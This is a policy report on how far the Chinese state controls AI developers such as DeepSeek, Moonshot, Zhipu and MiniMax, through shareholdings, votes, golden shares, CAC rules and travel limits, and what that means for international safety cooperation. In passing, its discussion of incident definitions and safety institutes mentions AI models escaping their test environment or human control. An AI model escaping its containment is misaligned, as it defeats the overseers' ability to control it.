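# State control of Chinese AI developers and the prospects for safety cooperation

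## Who builds advanced AI in China and what safety cooperation would ask of them

China and the United States are home to most of the developers that train the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, which learn from very large amounts of text, images and code and can then write, program, reason and carry out long tasks on a computer. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. In July 2026 the largest such model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third for overall intelligence in tests by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind two closed American models, according to *China Focus* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The same article puts Chinese models' share of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at 41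 per cent.

When people around the world run a Chinese model, a dangerous ability or missing safeguard in it can cause harm outside China too. Safety cooperation is work across borders to reduce such harm, including harm from accidents, from misuse such as cyberattacks, and from people losing control of AI systems. Whether a Chinese developer can take part depends partly on its own wishes and partly on the Chinese state, which has some say over every developer, to varying degrees and by different means.

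### The developers

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), identifies more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models and sorts them into start-ups, large technology companies, and non-profit or university laboratories. The type of organisation matters for safety cooperation because it determines who can agree to it. This would be the founder at a start-up, the board at a large company, and an institute director who answers to officials at a non-profit or university laboratory.

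An independent developer is a start-up whose founder holds decisive voting power, though it is still subject to Chinese law and may have state shareholders. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund High-Flyer. Its current model is V4.1-Flash, which replaced V4-Pro in September until V4.1-Pro is ready (DeepSeek, 2026). Moonshot AI, led by Yang Zhilin, makes Kimi K3 and released an upgraded Kimi in October. MiniMax, in Shanghai, is listed in Hong Kong but still controlled by its co-founder Yan Junjie. It released the open model M4 on 4 December, according to NetEase's weekly industry roundup, *【数智周报】DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码* (2026).

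Two more start-ups fit the definition less neatly. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University's computer-science department. Eight shareholders acting together lead it, and no single founder dominates. Xinhuanet's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) includes its latest model, GLM-5.4, among the November releases. StepFun, a Shanghai company that makes the Step models, has a founder in charge, but Shanghai state investors joined its January 2026 funding round.

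Platform companies are large technology businesses that also build frontier models, which are near the limit of what AI can currently do. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family, whose newest flagship is Qwen4-Max. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, launched Hy4 on 4 November, and *科技要闻｜科技周回顾（11.2～11.6）* (Gao, 2026) reported that the company would soon publish the model's weights. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, launched Doubao Seed 2.1 in June through its own apps and cloud service (Yang, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). Baidu, the search company, previewed ERNIE 5.5 Flash in November (Ziniu News, 2026, *百度世界2026发布多项AI成果*). Huawei makes the Pangu models, but other developers know it better as a chip supplier, since its Ascend chips run models from both DeepSeek and MiniMax.

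State laboratories are research institutes, founded or funded by government, that build or test models. Shanghai AI Laboratory is best known for its Intern series. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) became known in 2021 for Wu Dao, one of the first very large Chinese models. It now matters more as a place where researchers meet than as a builder of frontier systems.

Some developers don't fit these groups. China Telecom, a state-owned phone operator, is neither a start-up nor a laboratory, but on 4 December it released Xing4.1-Preview, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips and software. It is a clear example of a state-aligned developer, meaning one whose votes, funding, computing power or main customers come largely from state bodies. A start-up can become more state-aligned even if its founder keeps all their shares.

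### How the state exerts control

State control is the state's power to decide what a company does, and it is a matter of degree. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate filings by the business-data company WireScreen, concludes that "private or state-owned?" is too crude a question for the leading start-ups. It suggests asking who holds the economic interest, who holds the vote, and which legal entity the stake sits in. Beyond shareholdings, a government has three channels of control that no share register records: rules and licences, permission for staff to travel, and the supply of money and compute, the advanced chips that developers need to train, test and run models.

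Votes and board seats are the most visible channel of state control and the easiest to misread. Analysts often report look-through ownership, which they calculate by multiplying the stakes at each step between a shareholder and a company. If a city finance bureau owns 40 per cent of a fund, and the fund owns 10 per cent of a developer, the bureau's look-through ownership is 4 per cent. But the fund's manager usually casts the vote, so the bureau may have no say in the company. Conversely, a special management share, often called a golden share, gives a state body a board seat or a veto with a stake of about 1 per cent. On the reported terms of DeepSeek's 2026 funding, a national AI fund with 0.28 per cent got the only outside vote, while far larger commercial investors got none.

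Rules and licences bind every company, whoever owns it. Companies must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services, before they can legally launch it in China. They filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before, according to a July 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. During the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, regulators fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars and halted the stock-market listing of its affiliate Ant Group at the last minute. They did not need a majority of shares to do either. Companies can push back. In April 2023 the CAC drafted a rule that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output. Scholars objected in print, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and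 the final version was milder. Beijing has since drafted export controls on AI models, which would extend its regulatory control to what companies may send abroad.

Travel controls apply to individuals. Carnegie cites press reports that some DeepSeek employees have handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets, and that officials have told leading AI researchers to avoid the United States. Neither measure appears in a company's articles of association, and either could keep a researcher from a conference that the company's founder wanted them to attend.

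The Chinese state can influence AI developers through money and compute, without issuing orders. According to Carnegie, Chinese governments at various levels set up an average of more than 200 new venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018. When private venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in early 2025, state-owned enterprises and local governments led the spending on projects that used DeepSeek's models. A developer that depends on such customers, on a state fund for its next funding round or on a public computing centre for its next training run has reason to anticipate what officials want. The strength of this influence is hard to observe from outside, because a company that complies in advance leaves no record of an instruction.

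### What cooperation requires of a company

Dialogue is the least demanding form of cooperation. It includes official talks, meetings of scientists and conversations between companies, and it requires people who understand the technology and are allowed to discuss it and to travel, or at least join a call. China has people with the technical knowledge. WireScreen notes that 16 of the 52 figures on a 2025 list of leaders in Chinese AI had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its research laboratory in Beijing, so many of them already know Western researchers. Getting permission and choosing suitable delegates are harder. When the American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent mainly diplomats, who had other priorities, and the talks stalled. The newer US–China AI dialogue faces the same problem with delegates.

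A shared evaluation is a test of a model's dangerous abilities or safeguards that parties in different countries run together, or whose method or results they exchange. It requires access to the model. A foreign laboratory can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the company. Such tests are useful, but they don't involve the company's cooperation. To cooperate, the company would have to share something the download doesn't include, which could be a version to test before release, a copy with the safeguards removed so that testers can measure the underlying ability, or its own test methods and results. With a closed model such as Seed 2.1, outsiders can only send questions to the company's servers, and the company can cut them off.

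A company can also change its policy of releasing open weights. According to NetEase's roundup, DeepSeek has published a summary of its risk policy, which requires an internal committee to approve the open release of any model at or above the second risk level. Such a rule may make releases safer, but outside testers would again need the company's consent to examine the most dangerous models.

Incident reporting means telling an authority or a foreign counterpart that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. A company needs monitoring to notice such an event, an agreed definition to judge whether it is serious enough, and a duty or permission to disclose it. A duty to report to a Chinese ministry does not by itself allow a company to tell anyone in London or Washington, and may make the information harder to share once officials hold it. If some of what DeepSeek's staff know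 could count as a state secret, an engineer who described a near miss to a foreign institute would be taking a personal risk. Outsiders can test an open-weight model without its maker's help, but they may never learn of a near miss inside a company unless the company discloses it.

### *Anquan*: safety, security and control of information

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may cover a model that helps someone design a pathogen, a leak of personal data, a hacked server, or a chatbot that contradicts the Communist Party about Taiwan. In official use, the word often includes the last of these.

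The British government uses the term more narrowly. It hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and founded an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Under both names, the institute has tested what models could do if criminals used them or if they escaped human control. It does not assess what chatbots say about the government.

Seventeen companies signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024, and its English version promises "AI safety and security". Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argued in July 2025 that this phrase carries the Party's meaning, with political security at the top. Ten of the signatories contributed to a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main risks for developers to guard against, starting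 with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. In one set of sample questions, which a body involved in drafting the standards helped to write, advocacy of human rights can count as a threat to state power.

Colville was disputing a more hopeful view. Scott Singer of Carnegie had found in the same pledge "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on safeguards, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Carnegie's history supports part of this view. According to that history, "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until late 2022. Then senior academics close to government began arguing for measures against catastrophic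 risks such as loss of human control, and in 2025 President Xi Jinping warned the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, of unprecedented risks from AI.

The standards are Colville's best evidence, because companies have to meet them to launch a product. The group's own experiment is weaker. It asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu gave stock statements about government policy, and Alibaba's named some programmes along with official talking points. This shows that information control reaches the product, but not whether the same companies also test for help with weapons or hacking. By late 2026 some Chinese developers were discussing such risks. Moonshot deliberately limited its October model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model*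 (2026), and Tencent promised attention to cyber and biological risks when it opens Hy4. Most likely, *anquan* now covers these risks as well as keeping its older meaning.

Because of this ambiguity, an agreement would have to name the harms it covers. Otherwise, two institutes could agree to exchange "safety tests" and find that one has sent a hacking exercise and the other a list of forbidden topics. An "incident" could mean that a model escaped its test environment or that it gave a user a frank account of the Tiananmen protests. A foreign partner would want reports of the first kind but might not want to help compile the second.

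### Two hypotheses and the evidence for testing them

One hypothesis is that independent developers make better partners because they can decide for themselves whether to cooperate. A founder with most of the votes can publish a risk policy, open a model to testers or send an engineer abroad without waiting for a ministry. Such a company also has commercial reasons to look trustworthy to foreign users, and it trains the models that foreign evaluators most want to examine. If the hypothesis is right, start-ups would disclose more than state-linked developers and take part in safety cooperation more often. When they declined, it would be for their own reasons, such as cost or secrecy towards rivals.

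The rival hypothesis is that state-linked bodies are better partners, because only they are authorised to commit to anything. On this view, a founder's promise lasts only as long as officials tolerate it. In 2025 Carnegie judged that companies that had enjoyed fairly wide latitude over frontier safety might become more hesitant to depart from the Party's implicit norms. State laboratories and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutes that serves as counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, at least know what they are allowed to say. However, they may send delegates with less technical knowledge, or have none of the strongest models to offer for testing.

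The two views differ on how much a founder's vote matters once national security is involved. The answer may depend on the form of cooperation, since a company that may freely publish a test result could still be forbidden to report an accident. Both views could also be wrong, for example if a start-up has the model but not permission to cooperate, while an institute has permission but no model.

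Each kind of evidence on these companies has a weakness. Company registers give exact ownership percentages, but Chinese filings cover only the mainland company, not a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and WireScreen's figures are from a single date, 6 August 2026. Legal texts set out what officials may demand of a company, but enforcement can differ a good deal. Carnegie gives the example of a rule that online services "actively transmit positive energy", which was too vague to enforce. News reports are often the only source on passports and blocked deals, and many rely on anonymous sources. Figures on chips help show who depends on whom, but smuggling and computing power rented abroad make them less reliable.

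Companies write their own pledges and risk policies, so these documents are better evidence of what a developer is willing to say publicly than of what it does. Model tests give more direct evidence of conduct, provided that someone other than the developer runs them. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many leading models have performed differently in independent tests than in their developers' own. Records of international meetings list who attended and when, but they give less detail about what anyone agreed to and cannot show who wanted to attend but stayed home.

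## Company registers and funding rounds: who owns the developers and who votes

A shareholding usually gives its owner a claim on the company's value, votes at shareholder meetings and, if it is large enough, a say in who sits on the board. At several Chinese AI developers, these rights have been separated. Company registers are good evidence of who has a claim on the company's value, but votes and board seats often depend on private agreements. For an unlisted company, the only public account of those agreements may be what investors told a journalist.

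### DeepSeek's June round

High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, paid for all of DeepSeek's work until 2026, as Dina noted in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). In June DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan, more than 7 billion dollars, in its first funding round open to outsiders. Liang led the round himself with about 20 billion yuan, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The press had expected the government's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, to lead it. Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The internet companies NetEase and JD.com and a few venture firms contributed smaller sums.

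In July two new shareholders appeared on the register of DeepSeek's operating company in Hangzhou. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that they were Hangzhou Chengli, a limited partnership, with 8.52 per cent, and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, with about 0.28 per cent.

Tencent, CATL and the other commercial investors are limited partners in Hangzhou Chengli. In a limited partnership, the limited partners supply money and share the returns, while the general partner runs the business and casts the votes attached to whatever the partnership owns. Liang owns 99 per cent of Hangzhou Chengli's general partner, Hangzhou Chengce. The AI fund bought its DeepSeek shares directly and, on the reported terms, is the only outside investor with a vote.

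The government launched the AI fund in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the third phase of the chip fund, known as the Big Fund. Some of the chip fund's money therefore reached DeepSeek, but it made up about 2 per cent of the round. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (Guo, 2026) puts the AI fund's payment at about 980 million yuan. If that bought 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, the company was worth about 350 billion yuan, at the low end of the 52 to 59 billion dollars that Dina took from Reuters. Jiang's source gave 400 billion yuan.

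There is less reporting on board seats. Huxiu's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), a commentary based on press reports, says the commercial investors accepted a five-year lock-up and received neither votes nor board seats. It treats the AI fund as an exception but does not establish whether the fund took a seat. It also says the fund can vote only on matters of compute, a limit WireScreen does not mention. Its figure of 100 per cent of the votes for Liang cannot be right if the fund has any. DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms.

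### The autumn round and who votes its shares

DeepSeek began a second round in mid-July with a target of 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion, at a valuation of roughly 615.5 billion, according to the business newspaper Yicai. Rising prices for Nvidia's best chips were one reported reason for the larger target. In November the register showed that a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, held 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek and had 31 outside partners. Tencent and CATL's funds each supplied 9.5653 per cent of the partnership's money. China Mobile, the state-owned phone operator, and the brokerage CITIC Securities each supplied 7.6522 per cent, and China Telecom supplied 2.8696 per cent.

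Liang votes these shares too, through Hangzhou Chengce, which is again the general partner. It supplied only 0.0001 per cent of the money, but a general partner's authority does not depend on the size of its contribution. Guo reports that the investors have no votes, as in June. However, the partnership agreement is private and could give limited partners a veto over some decisions, such as a sale of the shares. No register would record such a veto.

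China Mobile's look-through ownership of DeepSeek takes a single multiplication:

7.6522% of the partnership × 17.265% of DeepSeek = 1.32% of DeepSeek

The reported stakes can be checked against DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum that shareholders have subscribed. Each holder's part of it normally sets its percentage of the company. The technology site IT Home, using the government's company database, reported that this capital rose 21.1 per cent, from 16,447,496 yuan to 19,918,707 yuan. Hangzhou Chengyan subscribed 3,438,974 yuan of the new capital, according to Zhidx (智东西) in *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). That is 17.265 per cent of the new total, so the reported percentage describes the company after the new money came in. China Mobile's part of the subscription is about 263,000 yuan, again 1.32 per cent of the total.

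Press accounts of the filing did not mention that Hangzhou Chengyan's subscription is 32,237 yuan smaller than the full increase in registered capital. Investors paid about 30,400 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, so someone paid close to 1 billion yuan for the rest, the amount the national AI fund reportedly invested in this round. Similarly, if Tencent's reported 10 billion yuan was 9.5653 per cent of the partnership's money, the partnership raised about 104.5 billion yuan, or 1 billion less than the whole round. Most likely the AI fund again bought shares directly and kept its vote. Its holding would now be about 0.4 per cent.

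The same arithmetic shows that Liang's own stake after the June round was 81.6 per cent, as WireScreen reported, rather than Huxiu's 84.29 per cent. When DeepSeek issued new shares in the autumn, every existing holding shrank to about 82.6 per cent of its former size. That would reduce WireScreen's figure to 67.4 per cent and Huxiu's to 69.6 per cent. IT Home reports that Liang's stake is now 67.42 per cent.

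Liang's share of the votes is much higher than this economic interest, because he also controls the votes of Hangzhou Chengyan and of the June partnership, which now holds about 7 per cent. In total he controls about 92 per cent of the votes. Even without the partnerships, he would have slightly more than the two-thirds majority that Chinese company law requires to change a company's articles or raise its capital.

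### How much of DeepSeek the state now owns

The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* described a round with many powerful state-backed investors. According to figures relayed by Zhidx, state investors supplied about 27 per cent of the money in the autumn round, up from 2 per cent in June, and about 19 per cent across both rounds. The state-backed investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life.

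STAR Market Daily published the partnership's full list of contributors, which can be used to check the leaked figure of 27 per cent. The five institutions just named hold 24.9 per cent of the partnership through their vehicles. Adding an investment firm linked to SMIC, the state-backed chipmaker, brings this to 26.5 per cent. With the AI fund's separate billion included, the state's share of the whole round is 27 per cent. The leaked figure therefore matches the public register, provided that "state investor" means any company the state controls.

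This definition is broad because it counts China Mobile and CITIC Securities, which are listed companies with private shareholders. A calculation that traced every holding back to a government body would give a lower figure. The definition may also miss state money invested through private firms. Monolith, a Beijing venture firm, invested through a fund whose backers include 13 listed companies, and the largest shareholder of one of them, Zijin Mining, is a local government's asset company. By the broad definition, state investors own about 5 per cent of DeepSeek, up from 0.28 per cent in July, but their voting stake is still well under 1 per cent.

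### Moonshot AI and StepFun: what a mainland register leaves out

Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. Yang Zhilin holds 51.8 per cent, a growth fund 11.8 per cent and a technology fund 4.0 per cent. Tencent holds its shares through an investment vehicle, and the other nine shareholders are individuals and partnerships. WireScreen traced each shareholder to its ultimate owners and found eighteen government bodies that together hold 18.1 per cent indirectly.

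The largest government stake, 7.4 per cent, belongs to the National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages a national pension reserve. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7 per cent, the central government's commission for state-owned assets 1.3, the city of Yangzhou 1.0 and Shanghai's asset commission 0.8. Thirteen more provincial, city and district offices have between 0.1 and 0.6 per cent each. These bodies invested in funds, some of which invested in other funds, and the last fund in each chain bought the shares. The two named funds hold only 15.8 per cent between them, so even if governments had supplied all their money, part of the government stake must have come through other shareholders.

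The eighteen bodies' combined stake of 18.1 per cent is scattered, though it amounts to more than a third of the shares Yang does not own. A Yangzhou official who wanted to influence Moonshot would have to persuade a fund manager, who answers to many other investors and has a minority vote against a founder with a majority. WireScreen separately counted stakes of 4.5 per cent for state enterprises, 3.6 per cent for government guidance funds and 1.8 per cent for state-linked insurers. Adding these to the 18.1 per cent could count the same shares twice, since a guidance fund may itself belong to one of the eighteen bodies.

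A more serious problem is that all these percentages describe only the Beijing company. They leave out any offshore holding company, where foreign venture funds and often the founders hold their shares, so neither the 18.1 per cent nor Yang's 51.8 per cent can be taken as a share of Moonshot as a whole. Press estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot, for example, range from about 15 per cent to 36 per cent, and neither company has confirmed a number. When Meituan's venture arm led a funding round in 2026, China Daily described Alibaba and Tencent as existing shareholders.

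A mainland company register can mislead about who owns a developer, as StepFun's did. In the last version WireScreen had, the founder held 99 per cent of the mainland company. Tencent and the venture firms Qiming and 5Y Capital had all invested by then, so their interests must have been held elsewhere, almost certainly in the offshore layer. In April 2026, with regulators pressing companies to give up such arrangements, StepFun dismantled its offshore structure and became a Chinese joint-stock company. It now needs a new register that lists all its shareholders.

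That register should also show how much of StepFun Shanghai owns. Shanghai state investment vehicles, Pudong Venture Capital and China Life invested in StepFun's January 2026 funding round, but the sizes of their stakes are not yet public. Yin Qi, who also runs the surveillance company Megvii, became chairman the same month, while the founder, Jiang Daxin, remained chief executive. Of the five leading start-ups, StepFun is the only one where a local government might have a meaningful vote.

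### Zhipu and MiniMax: listed, with published votes

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to disclose who controls them. Zhipu's prospectus names eight shareholders who have agreed to vote together and hold 30.2 per cent between them, just above the 30 per cent of votes at which Hong Kong's listing rules treat shareholders as controlling. Government bodies hold 4.9 per cent, and Tsinghua University, a state institution, holds 3.5 per cent. This combined 8.4 per cent would matter more than the same stake at DeepSeek, because state shareholders could decide a contested vote if the eight disagreed or sold some of their shares.

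The shares of MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, carry extra votes, which Hong Kong allows for some technology companies. His shareholding vehicles had 72.1 per cent of the votes at listing, and 22.7 per cent of the shares after the company sold new ones in July. If each of his shares carried ten votes, the most that Hong Kong permits, 22.7 per cent of the shares would bring about 75 per cent of the votes, which is consistent with the figure at listing. On a few matters, including changes to the company's constitution, each share carries one vote. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 per cent. WireScreen's comparison contains no figure for government bodies.

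WireScreen sells corporate data, so it has an interest in showing that its tracing finds what a company register misses. Its numbers for these two companies come largely from public disclosures, and for DeepSeek they match the July register and the November dilution. The Moonshot figure deserves more caution because WireScreen calculated it and it appears in no filing.

| Developer | Largest economic interests | Who votes | State-linked interest |
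|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, November 2026 | Liang Wenfeng 67.4% | Liang, about 92% with the partnerships he controls | About 5%, of which about 0.4% votes |
| Moonshot AI, August 2026 | Yang Zhilin 51.8% of the Beijing company | Not public for the group | 18.1% of the Beijing company, through funds |
| StepFun | Not public since April 2026 | Not public | Shanghai state vehicles and others, size unknown |
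| MiniMax, mid-2026 | Yan Junjie 22.7%, Alibaba 12.6% | Yan, 72.1% at listing | No figure |
| Zhipu, at listing | Eight shareholders in concert, 30.2% | The same eight, as a group | 4.9%, plus Tsinghua University 3.5% |

Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, although both sell rival models. Technology companies supplied about 42 per cent of the money in DeepSeek's two funding rounds, more than twice as much as state investors. Judged by economic interest alone, the start-ups depend more on the platform companies than on the government.

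### Platform companies and special management shares

Government bodies own almost nothing in the platform companies themselves. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), a study by law scholars in Hong Kong and Singapore, found no state equity in Baidu, Tencent, Huawei or Alibaba Cloud, the part of Alibaba that makes Qwen. The figures, collected in December 2024, cover each group's listed parent or main operating company.

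That method leaves out special management shares, which state bodies hold in subsidiaries. The Communist Party proposed them in 2013 for state media companies taking in private capital, and the government later extended them to internet platforms. Their veto rights can cover investment plans and executive appointments. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls, has bought such stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. The zero for Tencent in the table of state ownership is therefore accurate only for the parent company.

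The best-known example is ByteDance. In 2021 a company owned by several state bodies, including the CAC's fund, took 1 per cent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the subsidiary that held licences for the news app Toutiao and the video app Douyin. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The board of ByteDance's Cayman parent has no state-appointed member.

The state has taken these shares in businesses that publish content. At Alibaba, the reported shares are in units for online video and web browsing, not in the cloud business that trains Qwen. A director with a veto in those units can block a news product or an editor, which serves the political side of *anquan*, but the seat gives the CAC no direct vote on whether Alibaba Cloud lets a foreign institute test a model. To prevent such a test, officials would have to use other means, such as a rule or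 a phone call.

Cheng and Lim also report that Tencent's Pony Ma, Baidu's Robin Li and JD.com's Liu Qiangdong have held positions in national political bodies, such as the legislature or its advisory conference. An older study that they cite found that 95 of China's hundred largest private companies had a founder or controller with formal ties to the party-state. Such ties are weak evidence of control, because membership in political bodies is common among successful Chinese business people and also gives them a chance to lobby.

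### State laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have no shareholders. Whoever supplies their budgets and appoints their directors controls them. Local governments led the founding of the Beijing academy in 2018 and the Shanghai laboratory in 2020, with support from the central government. WireScreen classes the Beijing academy as a state-controlled non-profit and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a similar institute in Shenzhen, as government-funded.

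The laboratories' leaders are closer to the Party than the start-up founders are. Seven of the 52 people on the 2025 list of Chinese AI leaders that WireScreen used were Party members, of whom six were officials or laboratory directors and one was a chief executive. The laboratories' scientists still speak up about safety. Zhang Hongjiang, a former chairman of the Beijing academy, is one of the leading Chinese advocates of regulation that keeps AI under human control. A laboratory director can probably speak abroad more confidently than Liang can about what Beijing will accept, but controls less, because the strongest Chinese models belong to companies.

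### Is the state still a minority investor?

Cheng and Lim find that the Chinese state usually takes a minority stake in private AI companies and does not control them. Average state ownership across 15 companies that the science ministry had named as national AI champions was 6.17 per cent. Ten of the 15 had none, and one, the camera maker Hikvision, had 41.6 per cent. Without Hikvision, the average falls to 3.6 per cent. The paper's text counts three companies with state equity although its table lists five, and it wrongly calls Hikvision majority state-owned, but neither error changes the average.

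The 15 did not include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax or StepFun, so these developers provide a fair test of the finding in 2026, and it holds for equity. State-linked investors own about 5 per cent of DeepSeek, 8.4 per cent of Zhipu (counting Tsinghua's stake) and 18.1 per cent of Moonshot's Beijing company. As far as is known, they control none of them. The exceptions are developers that were state bodies from the start, such as China Telecom, which makes the Xing models.

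The second half of Cheng and Lim's argument, that the state gets its influence as an investor through board seats, golden shares and committees, is weaker. Their best example is the speech-recognition company iFlytek. In the early 2010s China Mobile agreed to buy about 15 per cent of it, later diluted to around 12, and received a seat on the board and a place on a new strategy committee. It also promised not to buy more without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. In 2026 China Mobile paid about 8 billion yuan for 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek and received no vote or board seat. The difference is due partly to the smaller stake and partly to DeepSeek's bargaining power, since it had more offers of money than it would accept.

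Some state investors disliked these terms. STAR Market Daily reported that one dropped out of the autumn round because its rules barred it from investing through such a holding structure. Other investors asked their fund managers to seek better terms and learned that almost nothing was negotiable. DeepSeek also screened the people behind each fund, turned at least one away, and gave participants little information about the company. Officials have to answer for the public money they manage, so a stake without votes or much information is hard for them to justify. A founder, however, sees a state director as a risk to the company's direction and perhaps to its foreign business.

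Few founders can hold out as Liang did. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to Chinese private-equity funds tracked by the data provider Zerone in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. Most of the money available to a start-up without a rich founder or Tencent's backing comes from the state through one or two intermediaries, so the start-up may have to accept a director of the kind DeepSeek refused.

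The state has its own reasons to keep its shareholdings small. Cheng and Lim suggest that a company with little visible state ownership attracts less suspicion from foreign regulators and can move faster. In an essay for The Wire China, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that Beijing manages its AI sector much as a large digital platform manages its sellers, and that it uses the AI fund's money to align DeepSeek's work with the domestic chip industry. On this view, the fund hardly needs to win shareholder votes. The better DeepSeek's models run on Huawei's Ascend chips, the more reason other developers have to buy those chips.

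The timing only partly fits Zhang's account. As Zhang notes, DeepSeek had already adapted its V4 models to Ascend chips when the fund invested. The investment therefore cannot have caused that work, though it may make a return to Nvidia less likely. Zhang also warns, in discussing American proposals for public ownership, that a government with a stake in an AI laboratory may hesitate to act against it on safety. The warning should apply in China too, where the bodies that regulate DeepSeek and those that now own part of it belong to the same government.

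### What registers cannot show

Registers can also mislead about the people they name. WireScreen attributes 1.7 per cent of DeepSeek to Pony Ma and 1.0 per cent to another Tencent founder, Xu Chenye, and treats these stakes as personal exposure in addition to Tencent's. Tencent held about a third of the June partnership, or 2.8 per cent of DeepSeek, which is almost the same as the two men's stakes combined, so these are probably the same shares. Large Chinese internet groups often hold domestic companies through founders who own them on paper, while contracts pass the benefit to the group, so a program that follows names up the ownership chain will stop at the founder rather than reach the group.

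Informal influence leaves even less trace. Government agencies must, at least on paper, follow legal procedures when they intervene in a company, but the Party faces no such constraint. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises the US Congress, concluded that this can make it impossible to identify how far the Party's influence extends. The commission is hawkish on China, but Cheng and Lim, who are far more sympathetic to the Chinese model, also do not claim that public documents capture every channel.

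Party committees are one such channel. Chinese companies with enough Party members, including private companies, are expected to have one, and a list of shareholders doesn't show it. The insurer Ping An, another of Cheng and Lim's 15, offers a rare view because it is publicly traded. Shenzhen Investment Holdings, a city-owned company, has only 5.29 per cent of Ping An's shares, but its chairman, who is also its Party secretary, sits on Ping An's board and on the committee that advises the board on strategy. Ping An reported in its accounts for 2024 that it had adopted all of its committee members' opinions. An outsider could not learn even that much about an unlisted start-up.

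DeepSeek may soon have to disclose more. It has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, with an application due by the end of 2026 and trading to begin in 2027. A prospectus would have to set out the voting arrangements, the directors and who nominated them, and the rights of the national AI fund.

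## What Chinese law requires of AI developers

Liang Wenfeng controls about 92 per cent of DeepSeek's votes, but rules on what online services show Chinese users bar him from opening a chatbot to the public without the CAC's approval. Since October 2026, export rules have also required him to tell the commerce ministry before licensing certain AI technology to a foreign company. Both sets of rules affect some kinds of developer much more than others.

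### Whom the 2023 measures bind

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures bind anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. This includes companies that sell access through an API, an interface that lets other firms' programs call a model. The measures also cover foreign services, which the CAC can ask other agencies to block.

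Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model, test it and publish a paper on it without applying to the CAC, though the general laws on data and personal information still apply. Research institutes lose the exemption if they offer a model to the public. Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted the public to use its model, so it sought approval and was in the first group to receive it, in August 2023, alongside Baidu, ByteDance and MiniMax.

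The measures do not mention open weights. A developer that only posted model weights on Hugging Face could argue that it provides no service in China. This argument is largely untested, since the leading developers also run an app or an API there.

A provider is responsible for its model's output as if it had produced the content itself. It must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and get consent to use personal information. When it finds illegal output, it must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. Under Article 19, inspectors can also demand the sources, scale and types of training data, the rules that human annotators followed and an explanation of the algorithm. Chinese regulators can therefore compel disclosures that a foreign institute could only request.

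### How a service gets its filing number

The measures require a security assessment only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the CAC applies this requirement to general-purpose chatbots.

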